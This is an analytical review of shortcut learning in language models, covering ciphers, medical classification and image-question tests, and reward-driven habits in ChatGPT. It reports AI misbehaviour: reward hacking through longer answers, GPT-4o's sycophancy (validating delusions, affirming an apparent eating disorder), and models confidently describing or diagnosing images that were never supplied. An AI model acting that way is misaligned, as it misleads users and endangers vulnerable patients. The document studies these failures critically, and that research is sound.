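OpenAI trained o1 to solve problems through a long chain of reasoning, but its accuracy still depends on how probable the correct answer is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on o1-preview. The model decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

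Task frequency mattered much less than before. In the basic tests, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. Its accuracy was 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second. But scores so close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues also made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also did better on the 13-place cipher than on the 12-place one, unless the answer was a highly probable sentence.

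OpenAI reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) o1-preview uses in its hidden reasoning before it answers. The model formed both kinds of acronym almost perfectly, but it used far more tokens for the rare kind. It also tended to use more tokens when the right answer was improbable.

The researchers suggest two possible causes. Each step of the reasoning is generated text, so the preference for common text could affect it. The model may also favor lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. They did not separate the two, since OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden. They propose letting the model run code for such tasks as a possible remedy, because a program that shifts letters by 12 places works equally well whether or not the result is a likely sentence.

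## Language models on medical questions and patient notes

GPT-4's bias toward common sentences does little harm in a cipher puzzle, but a similar bias could put a false statement into a patient's record. Medical records usually include a short social history covering drinking, smoking and drug use, and researchers want to use language models to turn this text into data. For drug use, the intended feature is what the note says about drugs. A model takes a shortcut if it relies instead on what people with a similar history usually do.

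### Drug use that the notes did not record

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on real notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records without patients' names. Each model had to classify the drug use in each note as current, past, or absent/unknown. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen-72B, and Med42, a medical version of Llama 3. The table shows how often each model reported drug use for patients whose notes recorded none.

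| Model and prompt | Drinkers | Non-drinkers | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no examples | 66% | 29% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48% | 12% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 70B, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% | 26% | 11% |
| Llama 70B, warning | 41% | 5% | 30% | 11% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on such notes | 32% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Med42, three examples | 67% | 16% | 57% | 20% |
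| Qwen, three examples | 63% | 47% | 53% | 53% |

"Drinkers" and "smokers" include people who had stopped, while "non-drinkers" and "non-smokers" include patients whose habits were unclear from the notes. Most of the models made far more false reports of drug use about drinkers and smokers than about the other two groups. Qwen made as many about non-smokers as about smokers, so its errors there look like a general tendency to report drug use.

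Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol to test whether the words themselves mattered. Llama 70B's rate without examples fell from 66% to 55% for drinkers and from 29% to 25% for non-drinkers. The word "alcohol" therefore affected the answers, but about four-fifths of the gap between the two groups remained. The edit may explain part of the remaining gap. In the paper's example, only the word "alcohol" is annotated, and deleting it from "Patient occasionally uses alcohol" would leave "Patient occasionally uses", which might well suggest drugs.

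The same model wrongly reported drug use for 71% of male drinkers and 54% of female drinkers. These percentages are consistent with groups of 104 men and 41 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. Among non-drinkers, the rates were almost equal (28% and 29%), and Qwen's rate among drinkers was lower for men (61%) than for women (68%). The researchers took each patient's sex from a linked record and did not change it in the notes, so men's notes may have differed in other ways, and the results are only weak evidence that the models used sex as a cue.

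The step-by-step prompt lowered the rate of false reports of drug use among drinkers from 66% to 34%, but part of that drop came from the three examples it also contained, which lowered the rate to 48% on their own. All the prompts also reduced errors about non-drinkers, and by a larger proportion. Without examples, a false report was 2.3 times as common for drinkers as for non-drinkers, and with step-by-step reasoning it was 5 times as common. The model had become more cautious about drug use in general, but it still associated drugs with alcohol. The paper reports only false positives, so it is unclear how many real drug users the more cautious prompts caused the model to miss.

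### Exam questions without the right option

Much of the evidence for medical language models comes from exams. Models now answer nearly all of the questions in MedQA, a standard multiple-choice collection, correctly, but a model could score well by recognizing familiar pairs of questions and answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

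| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 26 |

(The paper's text attaches the losses of 18, 23 and 25 to the wrong models, and Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, a press summary, repeats the error for ChatGPT. The table's own counts of right answers add up, so its figures are the ones to use.)

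Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" probably makes the questions harder for people too. Exam questions often ask for the best of the listed options, and a candidate who recognizes it can stop there. To choose "None of the other answers", the candidate has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, not merely worse than something unlisted. Of the 100 altered questions, 32 failed the clinician's check, which suggests that whether the remaining options are all wrong is often debatable. It is therefore doubtful that, as Bedi and colleagues argue, both versions require the same clinical reasoning and a model that reasons should keep its score. No people took the altered test, so we don't know how much of the drop is specific to the models.

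The models may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom right. That shortcut would be about exams and would not necessarily affect advice to a patient. A useful control would replace a wrong option with the same phrase. Accuracy should fall there too if the phrase itself disrupts the model's answers, but not if the model depends on recognizing the right answer.

The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the table. The test used only 68 questions, and the differences between neighboring rows are small.

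### Image questions without the image

The X-ray classifiers that recognized hospitals did use the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat models need the image to answer medical questions. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short written case with one or more images, such as scans or photographs of skin. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the accuracy with the image and the second is the accuracy without it.

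| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% / 83% | 81% / 68% | 66% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% / 75% | 80% / 65% | 67% / 37% |
| o3 | 85% / 83% | 81% / 67% | 62% / 38% |
| o4-mini | 80% / 78% | 76% / 66% | 59% / 34% |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 69% | 67% / 37% | 46% / 3% |

Much of this is legitimate, because a written case can describe the symptoms and test results so fully that a doctor would not need the picture either. Clinicians who reviewed the collections judged the JAMA questions mostly solvable from the text, and GPT-5 lost only 4 points on them without the images. The JAMA questions are therefore a poor test of reading images.

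The scores in the last column are harder to dismiss. Gu and colleagues chose these 175 questions because clinicians agreed that they required the image, and they excluded any with clues in the text. Some questions contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would score about 20%, but four of the models scored between 34% and 38% without the image. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to choose, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

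A further experiment suggests that the extra points came from clues in the original set of options. The researchers replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. If the text had contained useful medical information, irrelevant alternatives should have made the right answer easier to find. GPT-5's accuracy did rise from 66% to 91% with the image, but without it, accuracy fell step by step from 38% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The models may have memorized these questions from the web, or they may have learned patterns in how question writers choose wrong answers. Shuffling the options also reduced GPT-5's right answers without the image from 66 to 56, which fits partial memorization, though the difference is small.

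For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They interpret this as the models relying on learned pairings of image and answer, but admit that the new images may have been harder to interpret. The result also counts partly in the models' favor, because a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of the altered questions wrong.

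### The same test on newer models

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, repeated the removal test with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six collections, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. This measure does not correct for guessing. One collection consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that scored 70% on it with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. Still, the finding agrees with other results. In *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese licensing exams, commercial models answered 77.3% of radiology questions correctly with the image and 68.1% without.

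Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model on half a million questions from a large collection about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat all the leading image models on held-out questions, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. As with the classifiers that read only the second sentence of a pair, this is evidence about the test and not about the leading models, which had not been fine-tuned this way.

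The researchers then built cleaner versions of three collections by deleting every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on a full microscopy test to 15.4% on the remaining questions. Much of this would happen even without shortcuts. Three models guessing independently among five options would leave only about half of the questions unsolved, and the deletions tend to leave questions that the models find hard. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

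More worryingly, when the researchers asked 200 questions about pictures they had not supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, asked repeatedly to diagnose nonexistent scans and skin photographs, named diseases more often than it reported normal results or declined. Its diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, so checks that use such an instruction may underestimate how well models can score on a test without its images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examined the internal activations of two open models and suggests that some answers given without an image rely on patterns in the text, while others are produced as if the model had a picture.

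Removing an image shows what a model can do without it, but not how the model uses an image it is given. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping each yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer for the new X-ray was sometimes the same as for the original and sometimes the opposite. A model that read X-rays perfectly would change its answer only when the correct answer changed.

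| Model | Right answers changed, same finding | Right answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 24% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding had changed. The other three models did use the X-ray, but when the finding was reversed, they repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. Repeated answers are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because reversing the finding makes the old answer wrong. All five models are openly available, so the results do not carry over to GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems tested scored between 50% and 73%.

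### Doctors and models on the same cases

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the human comparison that the exam study lacked. Ten physicians and five models judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Some cases came from posts on a Reddit forum where patients describe their symptoms. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, and made some of them sound more emotional or hesitant.

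On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). The emotional versions lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. A rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, so the researchers also analyzed just the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, agreement fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' agreement rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases where their own majority verdict was stable favors them. The models' losses are still fair evidence that tone or gender can sway their advice, and the models differ so much that a buyer would have to test the particular one.

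Newer models may also be vulnerable. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the paper's own index by 39%, the largest fall among four leading models. All four did equally well at identifying which cases were urgent.

Real consultations are also harder than exams for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 948 questions from 238 exchanges between patients and physicians. Another language model compared GPT-5's answers with the physicians' and judged 41.2% fully correct and 11.3% wrong. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) had a model fill in clinical registries from patient records at several sites. The model's accuracy averaged 96.1% on questions about whether a drug or event was present, but 62.0% on questions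 about when something happened. Neither study varied a suspected cue, so the models' errors cannot be attributed to shortcuts.

### What would show harm to patients

A model's error harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Doctors may catch the error first, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they will. In the study, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. However, they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they judged that a citation supported it, compared with 92% when they judged that none did. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have accepted a source because they already found the advice convincing.

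Showing harm would require data on patient outcomes, ideally from a trial that randomly assigned some patients to care with the model and compared missed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and injuries between the groups. None of these studies did this. Sakib and colleagues argue that a false record of drug use could expose a patient to stigma and worse care, and Asadi and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses melanoma even though the skin photograph failed to upload. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither paper reports a real case. A documented injury would not by itself show that a shortcut was responsible, since models also make mistakes because of gaps in their knowledge. If the hospital had kept the model's input, it could test for a shortcut by rerunning the case with only the suspected cue removed.

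## Habits that ChatGPT learned from correlations in its reward

Most requests to a chat model have no single right answer, so developers also train the model on scores for its own answers. A feature that merely tends to accompany high scores can then become a habit. OpenAI has published accounts of two such habits in ChatGPT: frequently mentioning goblins and flattering users.

### How a reward steers a chat model

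OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that predicts text and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and receives a rating for each one. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each rating combines several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

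People can't rate every answer the chat model writes during training, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict human preferences. Raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model learns to give them scores *r*_A and *r*_B such that the probability of a rater preferring A is about 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model can match this by scoring the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chat model can then get a higher score on any prompt by writing a longer answer, even if it is no better.

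The same shortcut can do more damage in a reward model than in a classifier. Surgical ink can mislead a skin-lesion classifier only when it appears in a photograph. But a chat model writes the text that the reward model scores, so training can lead it to add the rewarded feature far more often than it appeared in the text the raters saw.

### Longer answers

Length is a well-studied example. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned model with a reward model trained on a public collection of human preferences, and found a strong correlation between score and length. That could be harmless, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. But *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward that depended only on length, and it reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback normally adds to fine-tuning.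 Under ordinary rewards, too, scores rose mainly because the answers got longer. The researchers traced the bias mostly to reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

This is strong evidence that length can account for much of what the training achieves. It doesn't rule out that the longer answers were better, and the judges of the final answers may have shared the raters' preference for longer answers. The experiments also used research models, so they do not measure the bias in ChatGPT's reward.

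Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. Its explanation resembles simplicity bias. A reward model has to compress its judgment of an answer into one number, and length is easier to represent in that number than a subtle quality such as conciseness. According to the survey, length also distorts the scores of reward models that rate reasoning one step at a time.

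Developers can correct for a feature such as length, but only once they suspect that it influences the reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained reward models with a penalty meant to reduce the influence of length, and the models with stronger penalties ranked short answers higher.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so staff began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked them to include both in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A 175% rise is nearly three times as many mentions, which can still be very few if the word was rare before,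 and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

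The instructions did not mention creatures, so OpenAI examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The intended feature was a playful, nerdy style, and creature metaphors evidently appeared with it often enough to earn extra reward.

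This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to score playful answers higher. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words went with higher scores, not the size of the difference. OpenAI could have tested the effect more directly with a counterfactual edit, replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in each answer and scoring the answer again, but its account includes no such test. The account also doesn't explain why the reward gave such high scores to creatures in particular.

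### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. The company tracked samples with and without the instructions during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in both. It concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

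Once the reward had made goblins more frequent, some of the model's answers containing them went into the examples for later fine-tuning, which may have made the next model even more likely to mention them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Riedl, a researcher interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026), explains that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic throughout a model, even if the reward applied to only one part of the model's use.

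The personalities changed by different amounts in actual use. The table combines figures from OpenAI's chart, as reported by Northeastern Global News and in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Cynical | +453% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Little change or a slight fall |

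These figures are hard to reconcile with an increase of nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two measurements have different sources, one being samples taken during training and the other users' conversations with two finished models. Instructions to be efficient or professional may also suppress a habit the model has learned. But OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, so it is clearer that the habit spread than how far it spread.

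GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread. OpenAI never offered that model with the Nerdy personality, but the model used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

### The repairs and the tests by outsiders

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop is weak evidence about the cause, because the withdrawal removed the responses that had contained two-thirds of the goblins. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. When it published its account, it had not announced results for a model trained this way. If the habit disappears, it will still be unclear whether the reward or the reused examples mattered more, since OpenAI removed both.

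GPT-5.5 was too far along for these repairs. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the text that Codex gives the model before every task. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). Such an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the rule and bring the goblins back.

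Outsiders have confirmed part of this account. Arena, a site where people compare chat models, reported that creature words became more common across successive GPT models in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this finding but also describes tests with different results. Its author asked several GPT models, ten times each, for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without Codex's instructions, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

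The author took this as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the habit. The evidence is weak because OpenAI describes a habit of using creatures in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. The open question about fantasy is a fairer test, but ten answers are too few, since if one answer in a hundred mentioned a goblin, ten answers would include no mention about 90% of the time. The tests do suggest that the word was far from constant in ordinary use.

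This is the clearest record of a spurious correlation in the training of a widely used language model. OpenAI identified the reward, the feature and a likely route by which the feature spread, while researchers studying someone else's product can seldom identify any of these. However, the account is OpenAI's own. Arena's data confirm that the habit existed but not where it came from, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the audit without the reward and the training data. The habit was harmless, though at worst it irritated people who wanted a plain answer.

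### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, a change to the reward had more serious effects. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

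The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had "been holding sycophancy in check".

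An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training will push the model toward flattery.

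OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part". It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. This explanation is less specific than the one about goblins, for which OpenAI compared the scores of individual answers.

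### What the tests missed

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests that could affect a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

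The trial with users had little chance of catching the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward. This made it much like a same-source test. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their feedback will flatter, and that will look like an improvement in the trial. The testers' impressions were more useful because they did not depend on that feedback.

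OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the model's metrics are good.

### What harm users reported

OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

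That exchange was a test, so nobody was hurt, but a person with the illness could have received the same reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. By its count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare bad advice could reach many of them.

It is harder to show that this update injured a particular person. Georgetown Law wrote its *Tech Brief*, which discusses the April update, in response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling." But the update was in full use for only a few days, and earlier and later versions of ChatGPT could also flatter users. To attribute an injury to the new reward, investigators would need to know the date of the conversation and the version of the model, and to try the same messages on the version before the update.

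### Why flattery is a different case

Few users wanted goblins in their answers, but many people enjoy praise and agreement. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer may therefore reflect a real preference. If so, flattery would also correlate with approval among new users, and a test on their feedback would not show that the correlation is spurious.

Flattery counts as a shortcut only if the intended feature is something other than approval, such as whether the answer is true or good for the user. People tend to like correct and helpful answers, so approval usually accompanies those qualities. That correlation fails when someone shows a chatbot a bad business plan or announces a dangerous decision. In Bell and Wang's terms, the correlation between flattery and a good rating may well generalize, but using it does harm, as with the pattern in Amazon's hiring data. If a model learned to pursue approval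 even when it doesn't benefit the user, that would be goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

Gathering more thumbs-up ratings would not solve this, just as more labels from the same workers would not have corrected the toxicity filters' errors about dialect. OpenAI first responded by saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The public reaction supports that distinction, because people liked the new model in the trial but many complained within days. A user might enjoy one compliment but get tired of repeated ones. However, a user may stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that supports their delusion, so even long-term satisfaction is an imperfect measure of what is good for the user.

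A rater may prefer a long answer because it is more thorough or only because it looks more thorough, and the rating is the same in both cases.

### Planted correlations in post-training

OpenAI's accounts describe training that outsiders cannot repeat. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, instead planted the correlations themselves. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared three methods of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant:

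- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, without a separate reward model.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad, which need not come in pairs.

Each training set had the planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of its examples. In one arithmetic set, for example, certain common words appeared in the correct solutions but not in the wrong ones. The researchers then tested the models on ordinary questions. Each cell below shows the three models' average accuracy, first for the sets with 10% planted examples and then for those with 90%.

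| Planted pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: contain certain common words | 55.1% / 56.7% | 77.5% / 78.1% | 80.2% / 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% / 64.3% | 78.7% / 77.9% | 80.0% / 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: contain certain words | 46.6% / 46.9% | 30.5% / 30.7% | 31.1% / 30.6% |
| Questions on a text: contain a date | 39.9% / 42.3% | 31.1% / 30.2% | 30.4% / 31.7% |
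| Questions on a text: never from the first 30% of it | 43.9% / 32.0% | 30.5% / 30.1% | 30.2% / 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: always "no answer" | 46.5% / 10.8% | 30.9% / 28.4% | 30.7% / 20.0% |

Planted words and dates barely changed accuracy with any method. Accuracy fell most with the set in which the good answer was always "no answer". A model that learned from this set to decline every question would have learned the pattern in most of the examples. A third group of tasks, which involved writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length, provides little evidence because accuracy was close to zero on two of its three sets regardless of the training.

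Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, describing DPO and KTO as more robust in arithmetic and SFT as stronger on questions about a text. But most of those differences were already present with 10% planted examples, so they reflect accuracy more than resistance to the planted pattern. On questions about a text, SFT started higher but also lost the most when the planted pattern did harm. This may not be due to the method itself, because the SFT runs went through the data three times instead of once, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) four to seven times as high, and so probably changed the models more.

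The test could also miss a habit like the goblins, because it measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can still include a needless date. A model that had learned to put a date in every answer might have kept its score. To detect that habit, the researchers would have had to count the dates, as OpenAI counted mentions of goblins.

The paper suggests that larger models may be more robust, but its results are mixed. As the share of "no answer" examples rose from 10% to 90%, the largest of the three models lost the least accuracy with KTO training (2.9 points) but the most with SFT (40.2 points).

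## Whether larger models and more data remove shortcuts

The mixed results for the three Llama models leave open whether shortcuts fade as models grow. Some researchers think that size and varied data largely solve the problem. Others think that a model trained on a fixed dataset, however large, can remain wrong about what causes what. A third group doubts that "spurious" has a clear enough meaning in language for the question to have a general answer.

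The effect of size may also depend on where a model picks up a shortcut. A model can learn one during pretraining (learning to predict text from a very large collection), during fine-tuning, or from worked examples in a prompt, which don't change its weights.

### The case for scale

The argument that scale reduces shortcut learning depends on training examples that break the correlation behind a shortcut. Photos of cows on sand, for example, push a model to recognize cows by the animal rather than the grass, provided the data includes some and the model can learn from a few. A larger and more varied dataset contains more such exceptions for most correlations, and a larger model may need fewer of them.

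In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained models such as BERT with older kinds of model on seven datasets. They trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on another. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, an older network's score fell by more than 35% on the new kind of text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs from telephone calls was 81.4% accurate on other telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

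These results suggest that the variety of the training data matters more than the size of the model or dataset. Larger versions of BERT and of a related model, ALBERT, did not have a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new text. RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, and one of the main differences is that RoBERTa learned from more text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe, an older and less robust method, used about 840 billion tokens and BERT only about 3 billion.

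The tests also changed the topic and style without reversing any particular correlation, so they could have missed a shortcut that works equally well in letters and telephone calls. Pretraining does not help in every setting. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust to noisy data than older ones.

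In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested the role of exceptions directly. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. They also fine-tuned models to recognize paraphrases and tested them on PAWS, 677 pairs of questions with heavily overlapping words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

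| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pretraining | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, a larger model and more pretraining text both helped. On PAWS, neither made much difference.

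Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models had learned from a few exceptions in the fine-tuning data. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, they counted 727 in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. (McCoy and colleagues found far fewer, evidently because they counted differently.) They then deleted pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. After they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of pairs at random left accuracy unchanged.

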